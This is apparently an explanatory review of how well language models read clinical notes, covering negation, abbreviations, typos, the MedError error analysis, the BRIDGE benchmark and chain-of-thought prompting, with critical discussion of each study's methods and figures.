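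Models that handle abbreviations well may still fail on whole notes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* tests GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models on different kinds of difficulty in medical coding. After a first round of fine-tuning, the models gave exactly the right code for 93% to 95% of the items with abbreviations, but for only 4% to 11% of those that described several conditions. On complete notes from real patients, the three Llama models were right at most 0.01% of the time. A second round of fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 1B to 98% on the items with several conditions and 69% on the complete notes, while its score on abbreviations, already 94%, rose by less than three points.

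## Terse sentences and negation: the MedError analysis

A model that can decode every abbreviation in a note may still misread the sentences that contain them. "Denies CP, hemoptysis" in the sample note has no subject, and its one verb covers two symptoms. The reader has to infer that the sentence is about the patient and that she has neither symptom. It is unclear how much this style contributes to the errors that computers make on notes, because most of the evidence compares sentences that differ in meaning as well as style.

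### What the reader supplies

These fragments are invented.

| In the note | What it means | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Feels better. Wants to go home. Will see in clinic. | The patient feels better and wants to go home. The doctor will see the patient in clinic. | The subject changes in the third sentence, and only common sense shows it. |
| Denies CP, SOB, N/V. Cough x3d. | The patient has no chest pain, shortness of breath, nausea or vomiting, but has had a cough for three days. | The full stop ends the reach of "denies". |
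| Denies CP SOB N/V cough x3d | Probably the same. | Doctors rarely give a duration for a symptom that the patient does not have. |
| No fever, sputum green | The patient has no fever and is coughing up green sputum. | The comma separates two statements here, whereas in "Denies CP, SOB" it separates items in a list. |
| CXR to r/o PNA | The doctor wants an X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. | "To" introduces the purpose of a test. |
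| PNA r/o by CXR | The X-ray showed no pneumonia. | "By" introduces the test that settled the question. |
| Can't r/o PNA | Pneumonia remains possible. | "Can't" reverses "rule out". |

Some real notes are ambiguous even to doctors. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 2, both from 2024, list the symptoms in 151 notes from Japanese primary care. Many of the errors came from lists that end in a single negative, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative," which could mean that the patient has diarrhoea but not nausea, or neither. Yoshihara and colleagues think experts would also struggle to agree on these cases, so a better model would not necessarily score higher on them.

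Negation can also change over time. In *Clinical concept recognition*, Lossio-Ventura, Sun and colleagues (2023) give an example from MIMIC-III of a woman who "did not have fevers or chills until the day prior to admission", when she noticed chills. Their clinical expert marked both symptoms as negated. That is correct for most of her illness, but she had chills by the time she reached the hospital.

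"Rule out" is easy to misread because it sounds like a conclusion but often introduces a question. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, had to settle its meaning when they labelled 6,000 English radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group for an alert system. They counted "R/O pneumonia" as a possible finding. They did not count a suggestion to use MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, because the radiologist had just written that the CT scan showed no infarct (tissue death from a blocked blood supply).

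A system can detect these distinctions and then lose them. Many systems retrieve facts from a record and pass them to a language model, and Stinard (2026) argues in *ClinicalBench* that "patient denies" can become "patient has" in the process. Stinard's example begins "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45" and ends with a plan to consider a statin if the patient's lipids "remain elevated". The sister had the heart attack (MI), the statin is only a possibility, and "remain" indicates that the lipids are already high. Even in Stinard's own test, the automatically generated reference answers to eight of the 400 questions attributed a relative's disease to the patient. Labelling each fact as present, absent, possible or a relative's did not by itself raise a system's overall accuracy, but accuracy rose when the system also chose facts according to the type of question.

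### Negation as the standard difficulty

For about two decades, the usual remedy was a set of rules. NegEx, published in 2001, searches for cues such as "no" and "denies" and marks nearby conditions as absent. This works fairly well because the cue is usually close to the condition. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, studied a widely used set of hospital notes from i2b2's 2010 competition and found 95% of the relevant words within nine words or word pieces before the condition and fifteen after it.

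Lossio-Ventura and colleagues tested six older tools, several of which include NegEx, on 27 MIMIC-III notes about patients receiving chemotherapy. Negation was clearly a weak point, with a best F1 of 0.63 for negated conditions. The best F1 was 0.86 for recognising abbreviations and 0.41 for misspellings, and no single tool was best at all three tasks. The misspelling score is rough because the sample had only 43 misspellings. The abbreviation score overstates how well the tools handle abbreviations, since the best F1 was only 0.16 for expanding ambiguous ones.

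### What MedError measured

In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how extraction programs fail when they move to a new hospital. They ran four existing programs from the Mayo Clinic and the University of Kentucky on 4,237 notes from three health systems in Texas. Some of the programs used hand-written rules and others used small neural networks. The programs had to find mentions of facts such as delirium, falls, smoking or the need for help moving from bed to chair.

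Trained annotators compared the program's output with reference labels and collected 1,187 distinct errors. The program had reported something it should not have in 707 of them and missed something in the other 480. The annotators then classified each error by its cause. The three most common classes were implied inference, negation and exclusion (text that the program should have ignored, such as instructions to patients). For instance, a note that two nurses lifted a patient into her chair only implies that she needs help. False reports of falls had many causes, including other meanings of the word "fall".

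Six language models, all now old, then attempted the same classification. Each received class definitions, guidelines and worked examples, and had to name the cause of another program's error. With 26 classes, GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.51, followed by Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's o1 at 0.38, o3-mini at 0.34, Llama 70B at 0.30 and Llama 8B at 0.12. With the classes merged into 15, GPT-4o reached 0.64. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators' agreement was 0.60 in the first round and 0.68 in the second.

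| Type of fact | Notes | Errors | GPT-4o's F1 at naming the cause (15 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as delirium and agitation | 846 | 481 | 0.75 |
| Functional, such as falls and mobility | 2,991 | 552 | 0.58 |
| Social, such as smoking and food insecurity | 400 | 154 | 0.51 |

Finally, the researchers used LIWC, a psychology program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, emotions and social life, to find features of the text associated with better or worse classification. Of 91 features, 48 had a statistically significant association with the models' performance. Models did better on text with more punctuation, negation words, emotional words and explicit clinical terms such as "encephalopathy". They did worse on text with longer sentences and more verbs, pronouns and words about social relationships, which Liu, Fu and colleagues connect with implicit meaning.

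In this part of the study, "performance" means success at diagnosing another program's error. None of the six models had to extract anything from a note, so the findings are not a list of what makes notes hard for language models.

### Why negation words went with better results

The result for negation seems to be the opposite of what the older tools' record would suggest, probably because the tasks differ. If a program reads "no delirium" and reports delirium, the word "no" caused the error and also makes the cause obvious to a reviewer. Negation can therefore be one of the most common causes of extraction errors and one of the easiest to recognise afterwards.

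The result for punctuation may have a similar explanation. Liu, Fu and colleagues plausibly suggest that punctuation makes sentence structure clearer. But an entry such as "Alert, oriented, no agitation, no delirium." has plenty of punctuation, negation and clinical terms, and few verbs or pronouns. The reverse is true of a sentence about how a daughter helps her mother to the bathroom. This one contrast between explicit lists and stories about daily life may explain much of the pattern. If so, the pattern hardly supports the idea that terseness is the problem, because the terse entries are the ones the models classified well.

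At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce four or five significant results out of 91, so finding 48 clearly indicates some real association. But the 48 features are not separate discoveries, because longer sentences contain more verbs and pronouns, and social words are probably more common in the social task, where GPT-4o did worst.

A more basic limit is that the analysis included only sentences that the programs handled incorrectly. Testing whether negation makes errors more likely would also require sentences that they handled correctly. Even then, a correlation could not show that adding a comma or removing a pronoun would change the outcome, because sentences with more commas also differ in subject matter.

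### How models handle negation and doubt

Clearer evidence comes from a direct test by Kocaman and colleagues, who compared systems on the i2b2 notes, where each condition has a label such as present, absent or possible. The scores below appear to be F1 scores.

| Label | Example (invented) | Cases | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Pt became hypoxic overnight. | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
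| Absent | No diarrhoea. | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | Likely small stroke. | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | Paracetamol if headache. | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Someone else's | Mother had MI. | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

NegEx scored 0.897 on absent conditions, about the same as GPT-4o. That comparison is shaky, because NegEx matched only 1,978 of the 2,594 cases. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the researchers replaced names and medical terms in its input with substitutes, as the data's terms of use forbid sending the notes to a cloud service. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells competing models. The ranking of the labels is more informative than the ranking of the systems, and possibility was harder than plain negation for both models in the table.

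Other studies from the same period also found that some models handled negation better than others. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) reports that two zero-shot models, GLiNER and one from Mistral, were unreliable on negation in German emergency notes, while a small fine-tuned model did well. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (2026), however, a classifier based on a language model handled negation better than the rule-based component of medspaCy, a common toolkit.

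In the newest result, from October 2026, Weng and colleagues had models delete every negated finding from radiology reports, then checked what happened to twelve alert words such as "fracture" and "tumor". The reports mainly used two kinds of negation, ordinary phrases such as "without displacement" and telegraphic forms such as "(–) Metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No". The table gives recall, the share of negated alert words that each model caught. The three language models received ten worked examples, while BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, was trained on 4,200 hand-labelled reports.

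| Model | Ordinary phrases (982 cases) | Telegraphic (169 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.968 |

GPT-5.3 Chat missed about five of the telegraphic cases and Gemma 4 missed about 31. This is some of the best evidence that terse form can matter in itself, since both kinds of negation state that a finding is absent. It also suggests that stronger models have nearly overcome the problem. A radiologist refined the prompt with GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have put Gemma at a disadvantage. However, a version adapted to Gemma's errors did not help in a small test. The prompt also explicitly described telegraphic negation, so a user who only asks for a summary might get worse results.

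GPT-5.3 Chat had an overall F1 of 0.974, and the fine-tuned BERT had 0.985. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, scored 0.982 and processed the 1,200 test reports for about one cent, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat. A hospital that needs only this task may have little reason to use a large model.

Doubt is harder to assess, because only nine of the alert words in Weng's test involved speculation, too few to compare models. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models recognise diagnostic uncertainty in MIMIC records. The best model without fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right in 5.7% of cases, and in 65.8% after fine-tuning. The improvement suggests that much of the initial failure occurred because the model had not learned what the task required. The task also differs from understanding "possible" in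 a sentence, because the model has to judge whether the evidence supports a firm diagnosis.

### Nurses, radiologists and dictation

"Clinical style" covers several quite different ways of writing. The first three columns below come from *Uncovering Variations in Clinical Notes for NLP Modeling*, in which Liu, Capurro and colleagues counted words in MIMIC-III. The last two come from *Mining the Clinical Narrative* (2016), in which Feldman, Hazekamp and Chawla measured vocabulary and grammar in the same collection.

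| Type of note | Average words | Negatives | Conjunctions | Adjectives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 156 | 0.66% | 2.46% | 6.8% | 107 |
| Physician | 849 | 0.45% | 1.59% | 6.1% | 29 |
| Radiology | 203 | 0.69% | 2.40% | 14.0% | 36 |
| Discharge summary | 1,402 | 0.73% | 2.63% | not measured | not measured |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Here a simple model predicted each word from the one before it, and nursing notes had by far the highest perplexity. They also contained almost 700,000 different words, compared with about 143,000 in physician notes, though they were only about one and a half times as long in total. Nurses' and doctors' vocabularies do not differ that much, so misspellings and improvised short forms probably account for a good part of the difference.

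No two types of note shared more than 30% of their combined vocabulary, and a program could identify a note's type from its words almost perfectly. Physician notes had a lower rate of negatives and conjunctions, possibly because of pasted test results, which contain few of either. Feldman and colleagues removed punctuation, numbers and common words before taking any measurements, so their figures don't measure how often writers leave out a subject or a full stop. Neither study tested whether these differences lead to errors in a language model.

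Dictation software can put a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, unlike a typing error such as "abmulating", which is not a word. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) examined 217 documents from two institutions. Before editing, the error rate was 8.9% in discharge summaries and 6.6% in other notes. In the versions doctors signed, the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%. The unedited rates are near the top of the range that Dalianis gives for misspellings in patient records, but a model that works with signed notes would encounter few of these errors. The low rates depend on careful editing, and professional transcriptionists had reviewed these documents. Today's speech recognition may also make fewer errors before editing.

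### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

To show that style causes errors, a researcher has to change the style of a text, keep its meaning and run the same model on both versions. In *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, twenty rambling patient complaints full of irrelevant detail. On average, the models did worst at picking out the medical facts. But they had no tidy version of each complaint for comparison, so the models may have done badly because the cases were difficult.

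Experiments that do make the comparison suggest that spelling matters fairly little in medical text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) introduced typos into 20% of characters, far more than a real note would contain. A model with 0.8 billion parameters changed its answer on at most 3% of triage cases, in which it decides how urgently a patient needs care. The same model changed 28% of its answers on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's explanation is that a triage case contains several clues to the same answer, so some remain readable despite the typos. Larger models were less affected. Across all the tests, typos changed 16% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers and 6% of a 9-billion-parameter model's.

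Redundancy helps less when the meaning depends on one short word. If a typo turns "no" into "now", the rest of the sentence may not reveal the error, as with the Swedish record in which one wrong letter reversed the meaning. Random typos rarely hit such words, so an average over many cases will understate the danger of the few that do.

Size does not fully protect a model against typos either. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) imitated the typos people make on real keyboards, and both small and large models lost accuracy on general text. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) altered short commands like those people give to voice assistants. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos had the largest and most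 variable effect. Qwen2 7B lost almost nine times as much accuracy as its same-size successor, Qwen2.5 7B.

In the same experiment, removing all punctuation changed accuracy by about a quarter of a point on average, removing capitals did not change it, and swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points. These results probably do not fully apply to medical notes. A command such as "wake me at seven" means the same with or without a full stop, but in "Denies CP, SOB, N/V. Cough x3d." the full stop separates the symptoms the patient lacks from the cough she has.

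In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on medical exam questions. The models mostly coped with changes in vocabulary but often failed when a sentence was reordered. One model switched its diagnosis from COPD to pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) after the description of a smoker with a barrel chest was reordered. However, the changes did not always preserve the meaning. One automatic substitution replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Some of the changed answers may therefore have been reasonable, because the question had changed too.

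Comparing models with people would help to separate the two. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the style, gender markers and format of clinical cases, then put the same treatment questions to models and clinicians. If clinicians also change their answers, the new wording may have altered the clinical picture.

None of these experiments used real hospital notes with the missing subjects, verbs and full stops restored. The closest is the rewording test by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, which detected no difference.

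## Exam scores against real clinical text: the BRIDGE benchmark

Testing abbreviations and negation separately does not show how well a model performs on clinical notes overall, because notes differ from exam questions in other ways too. The largest attempt to measure overall performance is BRIDGE, a benchmark from Harvard Medical School, Mass General Brigham and other American institutions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks, and the best model averaged 44.8 out of 100 when given only instructions. The hospital group's press release compared that figure with a score of 92 on medical exams. The two scores measure such different things that the gap between them cannot show that a model loses half its ability on real records.

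### What transfer means

Most medical exam benchmarks use multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Suppose that model B beats model A on such an exam. Transfer is the share of B's margin that reappears on clinical text:

transfer = (B's clinical score − A's clinical score) ÷ (B's exam score − A's exam score)

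In these invented cases, B always leads the exam by ten points.

| Case | Exam: A, B | Clinical text: A, B | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores, full transfer | 80, 90 | 35, 45 | 1 |
| Partial transfer | 80, 90 | 35, 38 | 0.3 |
| No transfer | 80, 90 | 45, 45 | 0 |
| Reversed ranking | 80, 90 | 45, 40 | −0.5 |

In the top row, both models do far worse on clinical text than on the exam, but a hospital that chose B for its exam score would still get the better model, with its full ten-point advantage. In the bottom row, the same hospital would have chosen the worse model. A low score can mean that the task is hard or the marking strict. Only a change in the margin or the ranking shows that the exam is a poor guide to choosing a model.

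The formula has weaknesses. It treats a point on one test as equal to a point on the other, and it becomes unstable when the exam margin is small, which is common now that leading models score above 90. It also needs exam and clinical scores for the same pair of models. BRIDGE provides only the clinical scores, because Wu, Gu and colleagues did not give their 95 models an exam.

### What BRIDGE contains

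The 87 tasks come from 59 existing datasets in nine languages, with about 138,000 test items. Thirty-five tasks are in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, five in Japanese, four each in German and Russian, and three each in French, Norwegian and Portuguese. The tasks range from choosing the right hospital department for a patient to summarising a hospital stay.

Some of this text does not come from hospital notes. Nineteen tasks use online consultations, in which patients write to doctors. The other 68 use health records or case reports. Doctors write case reports for journals, so the prose is edited. All three Norwegian tasks use NorSynthClinical, a set of invented family histories. RuDReC, a Russian dataset, contains consumers' reviews of medicines.

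For some tasks, the researchers also pulled the relevant fields out of a record and arranged them under headings such as "Chief Complaint" and "Examination". The model therefore did not have to find the facts, which is a large part of the difficulty when the input is a patient's whole record.

Each model attempted every task in three ways: zero-shot, with five worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. Answers had to follow a fixed format so that a script could score them. When the script could not read an answer, it substituted a random label on classification tasks and counted the answer as blank on extraction and writing tasks. A model could therefore lose points for ignoring the format even if it had understood the note.

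The reference answers come from the original datasets, and no clinician rechecked them for BRIDGE. The researchers checked whether models had memorised the test texts by giving each model the opening words of an item and comparing its continuation with the real one. They found little sign of memorisation for most tasks. The check detects verbatim copying, so it could miss a model that had learned from a paraphrase.

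### Scores by type of task

The table gives the best zero-shot score for each type of task. None of these models is recent.

| Type of task | Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 |
| Classification, such as naming the disease | Accuracy | gpt-oss-120B | 70.9 |
| Finding items such as symptoms and drugs | Strict F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 |
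| Rating how similar two texts are | Accuracy | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 48.5 |
| Summarising | Word overlap | Gemma 2 27B | 34.7 |
| Finding items with details such as timing or severity | Strict F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 |
| Answering patients' questions | Word overlap | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or strict F1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.9 |

F1 is strict here because the model has to get an item and all its details right. If a note prescribes "pred 40" once a day and the model reports prednisone 40 mg but omits the frequency, it gets no credit for the drug.

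The word-overlap measure, ROUGE, is the hardest to interpret. It compares the model's answer with a reference answer by counting shared words, shared pairs of neighbouring words and the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. BRIDGE averages the three. Suppose the reference answer is "You can keep taking the tablets with food." The reply "Carry on with your medicine at mealtimes" gives the same advice but scores about 9 out of 100, because the two share only the word "with". The reply "You cannot keep taking the tablets with food" scores about 82, although it gives the opposite advice.

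The researchers did not test any doctors on BRIDGE, so nobody knows what a good one would score. A doctor would score far below 100 on the writing tasks, since two doctors rarely choose the same words.

### Why 92 and 44.8 are not on one scale

In the preprint, the 92 is DeepSeek-R1's score on USMLE questions in a separate study, and the 44.8 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on BRIDGE. The press release, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, credits both to a single model. This error makes little difference, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE. The difference in scale between the two scores matters much more. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) interprets 44.8% to mean that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks, but the figure is an average of 87 scores, with no pass mark.

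A small invented example shows how such an average behaves.

| Task | Measure | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the diagnosis | Accuracy | Chooses correctly for 90 of 100 patients | 90 |
| List each drug with its dose and timing | Strict F1 | Lists all ten drugs and no others, but gives the full dose and timing for only four | 40 |
| Answer a patient's question | Word overlap | Gives sound advice in its own words | 20 |
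| Average | | | 50 |

This model would score 90 on an exam, which would contain only the first kind of task. The whole drop to 50 comes from adding other tasks and other ways of marking, while the model's skill at diagnosis stays the same.

The real figures follow the same pattern. The public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2025), lists every model's score on every task. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages about 58 on the 35 tasks scored by accuracy, 38 on the 42 scored by strict F1 and 25 on the ten scored by word overlap.

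In the tasks most like exam questions, the model reads about a real patient and names the disease. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 95% of patients in one set of MIMIC-IV records, but that set covers only four abdominal conditions, so the choice is much narrower than on an exam. On another set of MIMIC-IV notes, which covers a wider range of diseases, it was right 87% of the time. Both results are much closer to 92 than to 44.8, but they don't show that exams and notes are equally easy, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as in language.

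Giving the models five worked examples raised scores for 91 of the 95, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest average in the study. Its gains varied widely between tasks. On MEDDOCAN, a Spanish test of finding names and other identifying details, its score rose from 34 to 95, while on the four abdominal conditions it fell slightly, from 90 to 86. Five examples can't teach a model to understand clinical Spanish, but they can show it which details to list and how to write them down, so most of the original shortfall on MEDDOCAN probably came from not knowing what the task required.

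In the negation test by Kocaman and colleagues, which used i2b2 notes from 2010, GPT-4o did well at labelling given conditions as present or absent. But it scored 36.5 on BRIDGE's task from the same collection, which also requires the model to find the conditions.

Coding scores stayed low however the models were prompted, at around 15 even with five examples. The models probably lack knowledge of the coding systems, as Wu, Gu and colleagues suggest, and the marking is strict. In one Spanish task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just over 1%. Fine-tuning greatly improved exact coding in the German cancer study by Lenz and colleagues, so the low zero-shot scores do not reflect a fixed limit.

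### Languages and specialties

Average scores by language are weak evidence about the languages, because each language has different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked highest in Chinese, Spanish and German, GPT-4o in Japanese and Norwegian, and DeepSeek-R1 in Russian. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and their derivatives took 12 of the top 20 places when every language counted equally.

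One pair of tasks does allow a fair comparison between languages. MedNLI tests whether one clinical statement follows from another, and RuMedNLI is a Russian translation of it. Every model did better in English. The difference was small for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 87.4 in English and 84.7 in Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.8 and 83.7. A medical version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters dropped further, from 74.7 to 68.4. Some of the loss may come from the translation rather than the models.

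The specialty results should be read with the same caution. The best score was 76.0 in neurology and 22.5 in oncology, and Wu, Gu and colleagues mention oncology as a relative weakness. But the oncology score, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, equals the average of its scores on four tasks. Three use Cantemist, a set of Spanish cancer case reports in which the model has to find mentions of tumour types or assign codes to them, and it scored 21, 15 and 1. The fourth uses German discharge summaries of cancer patients, on which it scored 53. These results don't show that models understand cancer notes only a third as well as neurology notes.

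### Older medical models and newer general ones

Wu, Gu and colleagues compared average zero-shot scores and found that most models with extra medical training did no better than general ones, and that several did much worse.

| Medical model | Score | General model for comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5 72B | 41.6 |
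| UltraMedical 70B (Llama 3) | 33.4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 |
| MeLLaMA 70B | 32.3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 |
| UltraMedical 8B (Llama 3.1) | 20.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 |

The differences in the top two rows are within the margin of error. Those in the other three are not.

The comparison is unfair to MeLLaMA, because its developers built it on Llama 2, which is a generation older than Llama 3.1. Llama 2 70B scored only 25.2, so MeLLaMA was seven points better than the general model it started from. In this case, a year of progress in general models raised scores more than the medical training did. The reason doesn't matter to a hospital choosing a model, but a developer deciding whether medical training is worthwhile should compare models with the same starting point.

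UltraMedical 8B's low score is harder to explain, since it trails a general model of the same size and generation by nearly nine points. Wu, Gu and colleagues suggest that many medical models were trained mainly on journal articles and medical questions, with too little variety in their training instructions. Such a model may answer exam questions well but fail to list drugs in a requested format. Some results fit this explanation. With five examples, OpenBioLLM 8B's score rose from 14.2 to 33.1, and Meditron 70B's rose from 15.7 to 32.1. UltraMedical 8B also improved, but it still trailed Llama 3.1 8B, by 31.0 to 43.5.

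UltraMedical's transfer to BRIDGE was negative if its extra training raised its exam score, as developers of such models usually intend, but BRIDGE does not include the exam scores needed to confirm this. MedLingo, a test of abbreviations, allows a rough calculation using a different starting test. MeLLaMA 13B beat its general counterpart by 23 points on MedLingo, but scored 20.8 on BRIDGE, against 20.9 for Llama 2 13B. If these versions are comparable, the gain on abbreviations came with no gain on the wider set of tasks. Models this small often fail for other reasons, such as ignoring the output format, so better knowledge of abbreviations may not have shown up in the scores. Neither result rules out a benefit from training on notes for one hospital's own tasks, as New York University did with its Lang1 model.

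Model size is a less reliable guide to scores than it used to be. Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same family, but a Qwen3 model from August 2025 with only 4 billion parameters scored 40.0, about the same as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Small models that match larger ones are useful for hospitals that have to run a model on their own machines.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The article on BRIDGE appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, but the 95 models it covers date from 2025 or earlier. By 8 April 2026, the leaderboard had grown to 107 models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model, leads the zero-shot ranking with 46.7, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 44.8. With five examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro from September 2024 still leads at 55.5. No version of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini 3 appears among the top 44 zero-shot models. The strongest commercial models of 2026 are missing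 from the top of the table because nobody has entered them, so the table doesn't show how well they would do.

Small differences between the top models also mean little. One task is to predict from an admission note whether the patient will die in hospital. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 33% of patients, GPT-4o for 71% and Gemma 4 31B for 87%. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models in the study and among the worst overall, was right for 90%. Most patients survive, so a model can score well by predicting survival almost every time, as Qwen3 0.6B probably did. Such a model would be useless for finding the patients in danger. This task accounts for about a third of Gemma 4's overall lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash.

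The ranking with five examples is just as fragile. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Gemma 4 31B by 0.6 points, and nearly all of that gap comes from MEDDOCAN, where Gemma 4 31B scored 47. A smaller Gemma 4 model scored 94 on it, which suggests the larger one had a problem with the format.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Language models often do better at mathematics when the prompt tells them to work through the problem step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It would be attractive in medicine because a doctor could check the reasoning. In September 2025, members of the BRIDGE team reported in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that it usually worsens performance on clinical text. They gave the same 95 models the same 87 tasks with two kinds of prompt, one requesting only the final answer and the other requesting a detailed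 analysis first.

With the analysis, 82 of the 95 models did worse. GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6. The largest gain was 2.2 points. The researchers also tried five pairs of prompts on four open models, and all four scored lower with the analysis in every pair, by two to three points on average, so the wording of the prompts does not explain the drop.

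Wu, Xie and colleagues also report that weaker models were affected most. This is true of losses as a percentage of each model's original score, which averaged 5.8% for the strongest fifth of models and 9.9% for the weakest fifth. In points, the strongest fifth lost more, about 2.4 on average compared with about 1.7 for the weakest, since a weak model has fewer points to lose. The paper describes the relationship between ability and loss as almost perfectly linear, with an R² of 0.973 (1 would be a perfect straight line), but this is based on the averages of the five groups, which smooth out large differences between individual models. Within the strongest group, one Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters lost 6.6 points and another with 30 billion lost 0.4.

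To investigate the cause, the researchers sorted four models' answers by the length of the reasoning and found that longer reasoning went with larger losses. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from roughly 5% among the shortest answers to 15% among the longest. Models write more about difficult cases, so the researchers compared each answer with the same model's zero-shot answer to the same item, which removes much of the effect of difficulty. However, writing out the reasoning may still do the most damage on hard cases, whatever its length.

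They then measured how closely the reasoning kept to the note. A program called cTAKES listed the medical concepts in each, and the researchers calculated two figures:

overlap = concepts in both ÷ concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both ÷ concepts in the note

If a note mentions COPD, wheeze, cough and pneumonia, and the reasoning mentions COPD, wheeze and heart failure, two concepts appear in both and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 0.4. The coverage is 0.5, because the reasoning includes two of the note's four concepts. Losses were smaller when either figure was higher. Reasoning that strays from the patient's case is a more likely cause of the losses than length, which is probably not harmful by itself because a long analysis has more room to mention what is in the note.

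Numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, appeared more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers than behind correct ones. This fits the earlier evidence that abbreviations cause trouble but only weakly supports it, because tasks that involve more laboratory results may be harder for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI's o3 model also checked the reasoning for errors in three tasks based on MIMIC records. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. MeLLaMA 70B left out important facts in 88% of its answers, compared with 3% or less for the other three. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with nearly all the errors o3 flagged. One recurring mistake was treating an old condition as current, the danger that copy-forward creates.

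Reasoning can still help with clinical tasks when a model has learned it in training. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, are trained to reason before they answer and do so even when prompted only for an answer. These models did well on BRIDGE. Qwen3 8B scored 40.0 with its thinking mode on and 33.9 with it off. Instructing a model to explain every step seems to hurt when the model doesn't usually work that way.

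The study's design may exaggerate the harm from step-by-step prompting. A model that writes a long analysis has more chances to break the required format, and the scoring script then marks its answer as random or blank. On the writing tasks, a change in style can lower the word overlap without making the answer worse. Many of the 87 tasks also involve copying items out of a text, which leaves little to reason about. The researchers deliberately kept the prompts simple and did not combine reasoning with worked examples, even though examples helped most in the main study. The results are a good reason to test "think step by step" before adding it to a clinical prompt, but they are weaker evidence about current models, most of which reason by default.

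### How rare real patient data is

Despite its faults, BRIDGE uses far more clinical text than most medical tests of language models. In a 2024 systematic review in *JAMA*, Bedi and colleagues found that about 5% of 519 evaluations of language models in health care used data from real patient care. The review covers studies up to early 2024, and the share may have risen since. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios. The two figures use different definitions and cover different kinds of study, so they do not form a trend.

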